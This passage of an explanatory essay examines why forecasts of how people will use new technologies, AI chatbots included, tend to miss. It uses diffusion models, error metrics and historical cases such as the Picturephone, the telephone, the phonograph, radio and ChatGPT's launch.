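# Why technologists' forecasts of how people will use AI systems tend to miss

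## What a forecast of use claims, and how to tell whether it missed

People who bring out a new technology have to predict what others will do with it. A company needs a revenue projection before it builds, and a regulator may want a demand forecast before approving a new service. Inventors and telephone companies predicted how people would use the telephone and the picture telephone. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, engineers, executives and researchers have predicted how many people will use artificial intelligence (AI), for what, and how far they will trust it. Many of these predictions have been wrong, some by a wide margin. Explaining why requires first establishing what the forecaster claimed and what people then did, which is harder than it sounds.

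### Capability and use

The US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defines technology forecasting to include both a machine's performance and how fast it spreads. These need separate treatment, because a system can meet the most hopeful forecast of its capability and still attract few users. A forecast of capability concerns what a system can do when tested, whoever operates it, while a forecast of use concerns what people will do with it.

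*Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services* (Elton, 1991) describes a forecast from the late 1970s, when neither fax nor electronic mail had caught on in offices. Technical experts expected electronic mail to win comfortably because it needs far fewer bits to carry a page of text, but offices took up fax faster. Elton guesses that technical efficiency mattered less to users than things like conflicting standards and the trouble of training operators.

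Forecasters of AI predict both how people will use it and what it will be able to do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. The median expert expected that by 2030 AI would assist in 18% of US work hours and provide daily companionship for 15% of adults, which are both forecasts of use. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a later round in which panelists also forecast capability, by predicting progress on a benchmark of how long a task AI systems can complete. The share of work hours can't be calculated from the benchmark alone, because a forecaster also has to make assumptions about which employers will buy the system and which workers will use it.

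### Five claims in one forecast

A forecast of use can contain up to five claims:

- Uptake: how many people start using the system, and how fast.
- Purpose mix: what they use it for, as shares of total use.
- Reliance: how far they act on its output or hand it tasks, whatever they say about trusting it.
- Preference and retention: which product or version they choose, and what share of those who try it still use it after a stated time. What people say they want (stated preference) can differ from what their choices show (revealed preference).
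- Performance: how well they do with it. The usual measure is uplift, the improvement in people's results on a task when they have the system over their results without it.

A forecaster can be right on one of these and wrong on another, and an error in one can cause an error in the next. Elton attributes part of video conferencing's long disappointment to a mistake about purpose. Its promoters expected it to replace business travel, so forecasters looked at the meetings people already travelled to. Much of its value turned out to be in meetings that would otherwise have happened late, without a key person, or not at all. The forecast about daily companionship combines uptake and purpose in one number, and it doesn't address whether the companionship will benefit the 15% of adults.

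### Who makes the forecast

Technologists here are people who build, sell or professionally forecast a technology, including inventors, company staff, industry analysts and AI researchers. They have different reasons to be wrong. Elton asks whether a manager who wants money for a new product would tell superiors that its chance of success is only 40%, even if the possible reward made the risk worth taking. Entrepreneurs are similarly tempted to overstate their chances to investors. For communication networks, a confident forecast is also part of the sales effort, because early customers join only if they expect others to follow. Elton concludes that we should expect most new services to fail at first and most forecasts to predict their success, though he bases this on reasoning about incentives, not a count of cases. He adds that weak forecasters stay in business because years pass before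 anyone can check their work, and that people who choose to become experts in a field may have a stake in its growth.

Forecasts can vary with who makes them. The general public expected AI to assist in 10% of work hours by 2030, while experts expected 18%, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Describing a forecast only as what "people expect" is therefore incomplete, although the gap does not show which group is wrong.

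Superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate forecasts on many past questions, belong to neither camp. The label comes from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Each year, the winning team selected its top 2% of forecasters and had them work together (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014, *Forecasting Tournaments*). Some experts predicted that their luck would run out, but they stayed accurate for two years running, over hundreds of questions (*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*). But the questions generally concerned geopolitics and came due within a year (AI Impacts, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*), so the record is weaker evidence about what people will do with a chatbot in 2030.

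### Scoring a miss

Take an invented case. A company launches an AI assistant, and its head of product predicts that 40 million people will use it every week by the end of the following year. On that date 10 million do. The error in uptake is the logarithm of the forecast divided by the actual figure:

uptake error = log₂(forecast / actual) = log₂(40 / 10) = +2

The error is positive if the forecast was too high, negative if it was too low, and zero if it was exact. Because the logarithm is base 2, each unit is a factor of two, so this forecast, with an error of +2, was four times the actual figure. If the head of product had predicted 2.5 million, the error would have been −2.

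Businesses more often use the percentage error, which treats those two mistakes very differently. If actual use is 10 million, the forecast of 40 million is off by 300% and the forecast of 2.5 million by only 75%, although each is out by a factor of four. A forecast of a positive quantity can never be more than 100% too low, but there is no limit on how far it can be too high. *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy* (Tofallis, 2021) shows that people who choose among forecasting methods by average percentage error therefore systematically pick the ones that predict too little. The log ratio avoids this bias, so it is a better way to test whether technologists overestimate use. A percentage measure would exaggerate their overestimates relative to their underestimates.

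Suppose the same invented executive also predicted what people would use the assistant for, and that the company later counted.

| Purpose | Forecast share | Actual share | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolwork | 50% | 25% | 25 |
| Letters and e-mail | 30% | 25% | 5 |
| Casual conversation | 10% | 40% | 30 |
| Everything else | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The error in purpose mix is half the sum of the absolute differences, here (25 + 5 + 30 + 0) / 2 = 30 points. The sum is halved because each misplaced point is counted twice, as a shortfall under one purpose and a surplus under another. An error of 30 points means that 30% of all use went to a different purpose than the forecast assigned it. The error ranges from 0 for a perfect forecast to 100 for a completely wrong one.

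This measure doesn't show the direction of the error, and it depends on the categories. If the executive had combined schoolwork and casual conversation as "chat", the forecast for the merged category would have been 60% against an actual 65%, and the error would have dropped from 30 points to 5. Merging categories can reduce the measured error but never increase it, so the forecaster should set the categories in advance.

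The share of use that goes to a task can also fall while the amount grows. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) estimates that ChatGPT's consumer users sent 47% of their messages for work in June 2024 and 27% a year later, while the number of work messages rose from 213 million to 716 million a day. Someone who had forecast a boom in office use would have been right about the number of work messages but wrong about their share.

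For reliance, retention and uplift, the difference between forecast and outcome is usually enough to measure the miss. Measuring it is harder when the forecaster thinks the product may fail altogether. Suppose the invented executive had privately given the assistant even odds of success, with 40 million users if it succeeded and almost none if it failed. The average is about 20 million, which neither outcome would produce. Elton objects to publishing such averages for this reason, and also to the more common practice of publishing a single curve that omits the chance of failure.

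### A threshold, a date and a unit

We can't tell whether a vague forecast missed. Tetlock and colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, and that forecasters in trouble say the event almost happened or will happen eventually. The tournament's organisers prevented both defences by asking for numerical probabilities on questions with a deadline. They scored each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. This is the Brier score, and lower is better. A forecaster who gives 90% to something that does not happen scores 0.81, and one who gives it 60% scores 0.36.

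"People will use AI" is as vague as "might happen" because it doesn't specify how much use. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an ongoing survey of American employees, reports that as of August 2026, 16% used AI in their role daily, 32% at least a few times a week, and 53% at least a few times a year. A forecast that half of employees would use AI at work by then would be nearly correct if use means at least a few times a year, with an error of −0.1 doublings. The error would be +0.6 doublings if use means at least a few times a week, and +1.6 if it means daily, an overestimate by a factor of three. The date matters about as much. Daily use was 8% in mid-2025, so a forecast of 16% would have been one doubling too high that year and exact the next.

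Adoption figures also depend on the unit counted. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three American surveys from late 2025. About 18% of firms had adopted AI, about 41% of the workforce used generative AI for work, and about 78% of the labour force worked at a firm that had adopted AI. These figures can all be right. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but the 0.9% with 250 or more employ over half of all workers, and large firms are the most likely to adopt AI. A survey that counts firms therefore gives a much lower number than one that weights them by number of employees.

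Even when a forecast fixes its unit, the result can depend on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about "any of its business functions", and measured adoption rose from about 10% to 17%. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) attributes the rise to the new question, which picked up uses such as marketing and administration. On the log scale, the change of wording alone moves a forecaster's score by about 0.8.

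A forecast that people can score therefore names the source that will settle it. The panel's question on work hours does this. As worded in the Manifold prediction market *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, it asks what percentage of US work hours in a given year generative AI assists, as estimated by a future round of a St. Louis Fed study or a similar study that an expert panel chooses. Traders on Manifold spread their bets from under 5% to more than half of all hours, which shows the uncertainty better than the experts' median does.

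### Logs, surveys and experiments

Usage logs record what users did with a product, and the company that runs the product usually holds them. Chatterji and colleagues had the number of messages per day, the date of first use, the country and an age band for every ChatGPT consumer account. To learn what people used ChatGPT for, they had software strip personal details from the messages in about 1.1 million sampled conversations, and then had a language model sort the messages into categories, so that no researcher read any of them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar tool at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Outsiders rarely get such data. One exception is WildChat, a public collection of transcripts from people who agreed to share their conversations in return for free chatbot access. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) uses 37,845 conversations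 from that collection.

Logs give exact counts of messages but less exact counts of people, because someone with two accounts is counted twice. The sample that Chatterji and colleagues classified left out business customers, under-18s, anyone who had opted out of sharing messages for training, and conversations that users had deleted. Retention is also easy to misread. Within every group of sign-ups, messages per active user rose over time, but that average covers only the people who stayed, so it could rise while many others left. Logs also contain the advice a user received but not whether the user followed it.

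Surveys can reach people who use no product at all, and they can ask about motives and consequences. But they depend on what respondents know, remember and will admit. Some workers use AI without knowing it, according to the Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Others may prefer to keep quiet. *Underreporting of AI use* asked 338 university students about their own use and their peers' use, and found a significant gap between the two. Self-reports of digital media use often disagree with logs, a problem that *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies*, by Parry, Davidson and colleagues, examined across many studies. A company can combine surveys with logs. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) linked heavy users' answers to a pop-up survey with automated classifications of their conversations.

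Elton saw no evidence that surveys of potential users had any value as a guide to demand. That judgment seems too harsh for short-range plans about a product that already exists. At the start of 2025, around 9% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they planned to use AI within six months, and Allen finds that adoption at the end of June was in line with those plans.

It is hard to tell from logs or surveys whether people do better with a system, because those who choose it may differ from those who don't. To find out, researchers run randomized trials. They randomly assign people to use the system or do without it, so a difference in average results too large to be luck must come from the system. Tetlock and colleagues used this design in the tournament, where forecasters randomly assigned to a short training in avoiding biases did about 10% better than those without it. The same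 comparison, with an AI system in place of the training, measures uplift.

But people in a trial use the system because a researcher gave it to them, so their use is a poor guide to uptake. Elton says that laboratory experiments cannot predict demand for the same reason, but can test an assumption behind a forecast. Laboratory work found, for instance, that seeing the other party added much less to a business meeting than the promoters of video conferencing had assumed, though companies had already committed large sums by then. Field trials, in which a company or agency puts a service into a real community, come closer to ordinary life if they last long enough for the novelty to wear off, but they can still mislead. A two-way cable television service for older people in Reading, Pennsylvania, outlived its grant by years, yet the technology did not spread. Elton suspected that the place, or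 the money and effort spent on it, had been unusual.

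## How many people take a technology up, and how fast

The number of people who use a new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve. A few people adopt it at first, growth speeds up as others copy them, and then growth slows as fewer people are left to adopt. The sociologist Everett Rogers described this pattern in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) and sorted adopters by how early they adopted, from innovators through an early and a late majority to laggards. In *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026) take Rogers's book and an equation that the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969 as the starting point for a large family of forecasting models. Bass's equation breaks a forecast of uptake into three numbers, and a forecaster can get each of them wrong separately.

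### The Bass model

Bass (1969) assumed that the timing of a person's first purchase depends on how many others have already bought. Let F(t) be the share of all eventual adopters who have adopted by time t. Among those who have not yet adopted, the rate of adoption is

p + qF(t)

Here p stands for outside influence, such as advertising, which works on people whatever their neighbours do. The imitation term, qF(t), grows as more people adopt. Multiplying this rate by the share who have not adopted gives the speed of adoption in the whole market:

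dF/dt = [1 − F(t)] × [p + qF(t)]

If nobody has adopted at the start, the solution is

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p+q)t))

The third number is m, the size of the eventual market. The number of adopters at time t is m × F(t).

Across many past products, with time measured in years, p has averaged about 0.03 and q about 0.38, and most values of q have been between 0.3 and 0.5. A forecaster might assume a q of 0.50 for a product whose true q is 0.38.

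| Years after launch | Share adopted, q = 0.38 | Share adopted, q = 0.50 | Excess of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 3.8% | 6% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 9.6% | 13% |
| 5 | 33% | 43% | 29% |
| 10 | 81% | 92% | 13% |

The error compounds because each extra adopter in the forecast influences others. After a year, the company would have to tell 3.6% from 3.8% to know which curve it was on. By year five, the forecast is 29% too high.

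Simpler methods do worse on the same curve. With q at 0.38, the model gives 33% of the market adopting by year five. A forecaster who drew a straight line through the first two years would expect 21%. The total number of adopters grows about 2.4-fold in the second year, and a forecaster who assumed that this rate would continue would expect 114% of the market by year five, which is impossible.

### Why the size of the market is the weakest input

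The effect of an error in q shrinks again after around year five, since both curves end at 100% of the market, but the effect of an error in m lasts. If the forecaster in the table also expects 20 million eventual adopters and the true number is 10 million, the forecast for year five is 8.5 million and the outcome is 3.3 million. That is an error of +1.4 on the log scale used for uptake errors, of which +1 comes from the error in m and the rest from the error in q.

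Early sales also say very little about m. With S for the number of people who have adopted so far, the equation for new adopters per year multiplies out to

pm + (q − p)S − qS²/m

A company can learn the starting rate, pm, and the growth rate, q − p, from its first sales. The market size appears by itself only in the equation's last term, which is tiny while S, the number of adopters so far, is small. For example, a product that spreads almost entirely by imitation, with q at 0.38 and 10,000 adopters so far, gains about 3,762 adopters a year if the market is 1 million people and about 3,796 if it is 10 million. That difference of 34 is smaller than the variation of about 60 expected from chance alone.

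*The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (Baek, Farias and colleagues, 2020) proves that no unbiased method can estimate the size of a market until the number of adopters reaches roughly the market size to the power 2/3, which is 10,000 for a market of a million. A company has to wait about two-thirds of the time to peak sales to reach that point, because growth by imitation is close to exponential at first. Going from one adopter to 10,000 takes four tenfold increases, and going to a million takes six. The model's other parameters are much easier to estimate. The limit is looser when outside influence is strong, because many people then adopt without waiting for others, and sales data accumulate sooner.

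In practice, *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* reports that the estimated ceiling on adoption is often close to the number of people who had adopted by the last date in the data. A forecaster who fits a curve in the middle of a boom will therefore tend to conclude that the boom is nearly over. Bass's own test avoided this problem. His model predicted the height and date of peak sales well for eleven consumer durables, but it used their sales histories, which a forecaster doesn't have before launch.

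Forecasters can use data from other products. Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990), in *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, pooled 213 applications and worked out a way to combine the results with new data. Baek and colleagues likewise conclude that outside information about the size of the market can overcome the limit they prove. To choose m, the forecaster then has to decide which earlier products the new one resembles, and before launch that is mostly a judgment about what people want.

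### Picturephone

In 1970 AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, began selling a telephone with a screen for offices and homes. According to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, company officials predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s. That is growth of about 58% a year, slowing to about 25%, which is much like the middle of an S-curve and was a reasonable pattern for a product that succeeds.

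A year after the Picturephone launched in Pittsburgh, the city had 33 of them. AT&T gave up marketing the service nationwide in 1973, two years before the first target date. Even if a hundred cities had each matched Pittsburgh, the total would have been 3,300, and the forecast for 1975 would have been 30 times too high, an error of almost +5.

AT&T had some warning that demand might be low. In 1964 it opened public Picturephone booths in New York, Chicago and Washington, at $16 to $27 for three minutes, and few people used them. The 1970 version needed three pairs of wires where an ordinary telephone needed one, and an amplifier every mile. It had no long-distance service, and its black-and-white picture was about five inches square. Both parties to a call also needed one, which matters a great deal in the Bass model because the first subscriber has nobody to call and so almost no reason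 to sign up.

Historians disagree about how much these defects explain. Noll's *Anatomy of a failure* draws on market research and personal experience with visual communications, and concludes that the failure had little to do with technology or cost. Most businesses and households had little need to see the person they were talking to, and for some users the picture may have made the call worse. Invention & Technology describes the technical shortcomings at length but reaches nearly the same conclusion, noting that one of the biggest selling points was how easily a subscriber could turn the picture off.

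But video calling is now common, which is hard to explain if people simply had no need for it. They took it up on phones and laptops they already owned, at almost no extra cost, and could call nearly everyone they knew. Noll's explanation seems right for the Picturephone sold in 1970, a separate and expensive device that reached only other subscribers. It is weaker as a claim about what people want from video in general, and AT&T's forecast did not distinguish demand for the Picturephone from demand for video.

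### ChatGPT's first week

OpenAI's staff made the opposite mistake. The company launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, so quietly that many employees did not notice. According to a press report that the programmer Willison (2023) quoted on a blog, some of those who did know bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president then announced that ChatGPT had reached a million users within five days, so that guess was too low by a factor of at least ten, an error of −3.3.

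The story of the bets comes from one unnamed employee, and other recollections, several of which Willison (2025) collects, differ on how little the company expected. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it". Forbes also reported that the company had decided to shelve the chatbot that autumn, then reversed course in November after the alternatives failed to catch on internally. John Schulman, a researcher there, remembered expecting it to gain a following, but nothing like mainstream popularity. These accounts can all be true, since 100,000 people in a week would have counted as a following, and they agree that nobody predicted the scale.

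The Bass model may explain why first-week uptake was so hard to guess. In the first days almost nobody has adopted, so uptake depends on pm, the strength of outside influence (p) multiplied by the market size (m), and nobody had measured the market size for ChatGPT. ChatGPT also had none of Picturephone's obstacles, since it ran in a web browser and a user did not need anyone else to have it. Schulman recalled a Twitter feed full of ChatGPT screenshots in the days after release. This was imitation working within days, whereas Bass had measured it over years of television and refrigerator sales.

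The forecasts also had different audiences. AT&T's numbers were public predictions about a service it was trying to sell, so by Elton's argument about incentives we would expect them to be too high. A guess in an office betting pool doesn't have to persuade anyone. Two cases are too few to establish that incentives determine whether a forecast is too high or too low, but they do show that technologists don't always overestimate.

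### The share of work hours

The median forecast of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), that generative AI will assist in 18% of American work hours by 2030, is a better test than either of these because anyone will be able to score it. The Forecasting Research Institute began surveying the panel in June 2025. Its experts include highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, policy specialists and technical staff at leading AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote out their reasons. For work hours, each gave a low, middle and high estimate.

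Murphy and colleagues report median forecasts of 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030. The middle half of the experts' forecasts for 2030 ranged from 9% to 30%. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts across the panel's questions, so working in the industry did not by itself make forecasts much higher.

Some accounts of this forecast call it a ninefold rise and others a fourfold one, and both figures come from the panel's own report. The survey showed panelists a starting value of 2%, taken from an early version of a study by Bick, Blandin and Deming, economists who run nationally representative surveys of Americans. A later version put the share in November 2024 at between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The panel's forecast for 2025 was no higher than the level already reached in 2024, as we would expect if people adjust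 upward from a starting value that is too low. The measure itself is also uncertain, since the top of the range is four times the bottom, about the same ratio as the rise the panel expects by 2030.

The trend is probably more reliable than the level, because respondents are asked in the same way each time. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* puts the latest figure at 6.3%, for the second quarter of 2026. If the share keeps rising by about 1.5 percentage points a year, it will be near 8% in mid-2027 and 12% in mid-2030. If it instead keeps growing by about a third each year, it will also be near 8% in 2027 but about 20% in 2030. The panel's forecast for 2027 is therefore on course, but the data so far are consistent with both its 18% forecast for 2030 and a much lower figure. The public's median forecast for 2030, 10%, is below even the 12% projection.

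The panelists' written reasons show that much of their disagreement is about the ceiling. One who forecast a high share cited an estimate that software built on language models could speed up 47% to 56% of all work tasks, and treated the gap between that and current use as room for growth. Others started from jobs that generative AI can't do much for, such as plumbing, childcare and construction. On AI companionship, one panelist expected use to level off at about a quarter of adults, the share who go to therapy, while another pointed to the half of adults who report loneliness. These panelists were guessing m from different comparison groups, and survey data from 2025 could not have settled who was right.

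One panelist raised a measurement problem that would remain even if everyone agreed on the ceiling. If AI cuts the time to write a legal brief from five hours to 30 minutes, it is unclear whether it has assisted with five hours of work or half an hour. If AI takes over a job completely, the assisted hours for that job fall to zero. The measured share of hours assisted by AI could therefore level off or decline while AI does more of the work, and a forecaster who correctly expected AI to do more would score badly.

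### "Too ambitious on timelines"

In August 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the podcaster David Senra that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026) reports that Altman blamed inertia in the economy, because people keep buying from the same companies and want to use their tools in the same way. He welcomed this inertia because it should make the transition slower and smoother.

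TechSpot compares Altman's remark with a survey in which almost 49% of American adults used AI chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, and supposes that this is well below what he expected. But Altman was talking about how fast the economy changes its habits, and he gave no number or date that could be checked. OpenAI's staff greatly underestimated how many people would try a free chatbot, while Altman, its chief executive, overestimated how fast businesses would replace their suppliers and routines. These errors are consistent, because a person can decide to try a website in a minute without affecting anyone else, and a business can't change its suppliers and routines that easily.

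Altman concedes that he was wrong about speed. In Bass's terms, the curve is flatter than expected but m is unchanged. This is a natural reading for someone who sells the product, and it may be correct. AT&T likewise conceded an error of speed when it said that Picturephone would probably see no "general residential use" until the 1990s, and that soon looked optimistic too. People also don't always give up old habits. The Dvorak keyboard dates from 1932, and although Langrené and colleagues call it much better to use than the standard QWERTY layout, it has never spread. A forecaster who blames old habits should therefore say what share of people will have dropped them and by what date, because otherwise the claim can never turn out wrong.

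### Setting up and staying

Apart from the survey figures, all of these counts are of people who start using a technology. Bass's equation describes first purchases, which are a fair stand-in for use when the buyer has paid for a television and put it in the living room, but a poor one when the product is a free account. If a company launched a free AI agent and announced six weeks later that 10 million people had set up accounts, that would be strong evidence of interest. But a total of accounts ever set up cannot fall, so it would still be 10 million if nobody had opened the agent again. Forecasts of smart-speaker ownership have the same problem, because people still own speakers they have stopped using.

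To estimate users from set-ups, a forecaster needs the retention rate at a stated time after sign-up. Six weeks into a launch, many of the people in the total have had the product for only a few days and have hardly had time to stop using it. If 30% of the imagined 10 million were still using the agent three months after signing up, it would have 3 million users, and if 70% were, it would have 7 million. A company that planned for 7 million and got 3 million would have an error of +1.2, even though its count of set-ups was exact.

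The Bass model can be extended to include people who stop using a technology. Langrené and colleagues describe a version that subtracts a term μS, where μ is the rate at which adopters leave. Those who leave can adopt again later. With p at 0.03, q at 0.38 and no one leaving, the whole market eventually adopts. If users leave at a rate of 0.2 a year, the number of current users levels off at about 54% of the market, and at a rate of 0.4 it levels off at 22%. Data on new sign-ups alone would not be enough to tell which of these levels a product was heading for.

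Surveys that ask about the past week avoid counting people who tried a product once and left. The share of employed Americans who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the FRED Blog. But people who keep using a product may use it very little. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) calls adoption widespread but shallow. At least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations, but at least half use it in only 40% of occupations.

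These figures allow a rough check on LEAP's forecast. If 39.2% of workers use AI in a given week and it assists with 6.3% of all work hours, then it assists with about 16% of its users' hours, assuming they work about as long as everyone else. The same calculation for late 2024 gives 14% to 15%, so most of the growth since then has come from more people using AI, and only a little from each person using it more. More users alone can't raise the share of all work hours to the forecast 18%, because even if every worker used AI every week, it would assist with only 16% of hours at today's rate of use per person.

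## What the telephone, the phonograph and voice assistants were meant for, and what people did with them

The companies that sold the first telephones, phonographs and smart speakers each expected one main use, but most customers came to prefer another. Something similar happened with radio. Some of these misjudgments lasted for decades because the companies had built their designs, prices and sales work around the use they expected.

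### The telephone

After Alexander Graham Bell introduced the telephone in 1876, companies marketed it mainly to businesses. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Texting Isn't the First New Technology Thought to Impair Social Skills*, doctors and drugstores bought telephones to handle orders, and business owners had telephones at home so their offices could reach them. The sociologist Claude Fischer (1990), in *"Gardez le contact!"*, a history of American telephone advertising, attributes this to the telegraph. Promoters saw the telephone as its direct descendant and assumed people would use it the same way, for short, important messages.

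According to Tom Vanderbilt's essay *The Call of the Future*, many businessmen relied on letters and telegrams for complex information and thought a scratchy voice on the telephone could only supplement them. William Preece, chief engineer of the British postal service, thought America had a use for the telephone but Britain had plenty of messengers and errand boys.

Customers soon used the telephone to chat. In 1909 a telephone company manager surveyed calls and found that 30% were "idle gossip", lasting 7.5 minutes on average. If the other calls averaged two minutes, gossip took up about 60% of total talking time.

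The manager disliked what he found, and so did the industry. Companies printed notices in telephone directories about proper use, which meant keeping calls short, as Fischer explained in WNYC Studios' *Smooth Operator*. They also had a financial reason to discourage long chats, which tied up the line and earned nothing extra where customers paid a flat rate for local calls.

A minority of AT&T's executives disagreed. In company letters from the 1890s and 1900s, they argued that farmers, working-class families and women would pay for social conversation, and colleagues dismissed them as "ridiculous dreamers", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Telephone's Rise Was Shaped by Courts and Lobbying, Not Just Wires* (2026), which reports a recent talk by Fischer. In the talk, Fischer dated the change of policy to about 1907, when new owners brought in managers from sales and public relations, but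 in the WNYC interview he put it in the 1920s. The change was probably gradual enough to fit both dates. A California company was already advertising the telephone as a cure for the loneliness of farmers' wives in 1911, yet an AT&T vice-president still had to argue the point to the company's sales managers in June 1928.

That vice-president was Arthur Page. In a 1928 speech, *Public Relations and Sales*, he attacked the view that customers should not use the telephone for "frivolous conversation". He thought this made no more commercial sense than car makers asking buyers to drive only on serious errands. Over five years the number of telephones had grown by 29%, while power companies' sales of electricity had grown 81%. Page thought the company had served offices well but homes badly, and he was puzzled by an article for its journal that boasted of how little American families spent on telephones.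 He blamed monopoly, which in his view tends to give people "what it thinks they ought to have".

The company's managers made the same mistake with the transatlantic telephone, which opened in 1927 at $75 for three minutes. They expected most of the income to come from businessmen in a hurry. According to Time magazine, 43% of calls were social or frivolous even at that price, another 28% were miscellaneous "human interest" calls, and 25% were bankers and brokers talking business.

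Accounts differ on who made the telephone a way to socialize. In a 1909 advertisement, the Bell System, AT&T's network of companies, claimed to have created the need for the telephone and then supplied it. Fischer credits consumers alone. The count of calls from the same year supports him, because people were gossiping while managers still wanted them to stop. But "alone" seems too strong. In Europe, governments took over the telephone companies and ran them as a branch of the telegraph. A University of Houston radio essay describes telephones there as so businesslike that nobody would have used one for a social invitation. If that is accurate, users needed a company that at least tolerated social calls.

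The same essay credits Bell with expecting social use from the start. Thomas Edison also expected it, in a way, but he considered it a problem. In 1878 he wrote that the telephone was restricted to "simple conversational chit-chat" because it left no record. He proposed attaching his phonograph to it so that businessmen could make agreements by telephone.

### Edison's list

That invention was the phonograph, which recorded sound by pressing it into a sheet of tinfoil. Edison had built it in 1877, and the next year he set out its probable uses in *The Phonograph and its Future* (1878), an article for the North American Review. He took them in this order:

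1. Letter-writing
2. Other dictation, such as testimony in court
3. Books read aloud, for blind people, hospital patients and anyone whose hands and eyes were busy
4. Teaching, especially elocution and spelling
5. Music
6. A family record of voices, including the last words of the dying
7. Books copied in quantity from a master recording
8. Musical boxes
9. Talking toys
10. Clocks that call people to lunch
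11. Advertising
12. Speeches by famous people
13. Recording telephone calls

Later summaries such as *Edison Describes Future Uses for his Phonograph* shorten Edison's list of uses and put music fourth. Nearly everything he listed came to exist, and he had no doubt that people would use the phonograph for music. His mistake was to call letter-writing and dictation its "main utility", when most people came to buy one for music.

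The ranking mattered because Edison designed the standard machine around it. He reported that his assistants could take down newspaper columns from the phonograph without losing a word, and that the only perceptible loss was in the quality of the voice, "a non-essential in the practical application of the apparatus". That is true of a business letter, but quality is most of what a listener wants from a song, and Edison admitted further on that he could not yet promise it for a soprano's voice. He also imagined recorded music as more like a letter than a record sold in a shop. His first example was a friend who sings into the machine in the morning to entertain guests in the evening.

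Ten years later, in *The Perfected Phonograph* (1888), Edison declared his predictions "now verified" because an improved machine would be with the public by the time the article appeared. He was reporting that the machine could do what he had listed, but customers had not yet had the chance to show which uses they valued most.

The North American Phonograph Company leased phonographs to offices for dictation, but business was poor. In November 1889 Louis Glass, who ran its San Francisco affiliate, put a coin-operated phonograph that played music in a saloon, and it took in about $1,000 in six months. The October 1892 issue of The Phonogram, the official magazine of the American phonograph companies, carried an article on dictation and a list of musical records, including bands, cornets and banjos. Offices kept buying dictation machines for much of the next century, but dictation, Edison's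 first purpose for the phonograph, was a much smaller business than music, his fifth.

### Radio

Radio began as a wireless telegraph. From the late 1890s, Guglielmo Marconi's company sold it for sending messages from one point to another where no wire could reach, mainly between ships and the shore. Anyone with a receiver could listen in, which engineers considered a defect because it made messages insecure.

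Amateurs built their own sets and enjoyed listening in. One of them was Frank Conrad, an engineer at the electrical company Westinghouse in Pittsburgh. While testing a transmitter in his garage in 1919, he began playing phonograph records into the microphone. Listeners wrote in with requests, and he started to give concerts at fixed times. In September 1920 a local department store advertised receivers for hearing them. Harry Davis, a Westinghouse vice-president, saw the advertisement and concluded that the company could sell receivers to everyone if it supplied something to hear. Its station, KDKA, went on the air on November 2 with the results of the presidential election. By the end of 1922 the United States had more than 500 broadcasting stations.

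The idea of sending one message to many people was older than the radio amateurs. From the 1890s, the Telephone Herald in Budapest read news bulletins to subscribers over the telephone. The telegraph also first carried messages between individuals, but the historian Menahem Blondheim notes that news for the press became its most profitable business. The amateurs added evidence that ordinary people would sit at home and listen.

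David Sarnoff of the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) forecast the home market for radio very well. In January 1920, months before the radio station KDKA opened, he proposed selling a "Radio Music Box" for the home and predicted sales of $7.5 million in the first year, $22.5 million in the second and $45 million in the third. RCA's sales from 1922 to 1924 were about $11 million, $22.5 million and $50 million. On the log scale, his errors were −0.6, 0 and −0.2. Like Marconi's company, Sarnoff reasoned by analogy with familiar products, but he compared radio to the piano and the phonograph, while the company had compared it to the telegraph.

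### The $40 billion forecast

In 2014 Amazon released the Echo, a smart speaker that takes spoken commands and answers through a voice assistant called Alexa. Amazon sold the devices cheaply and expected to make money when people used them, partly from their shopping.

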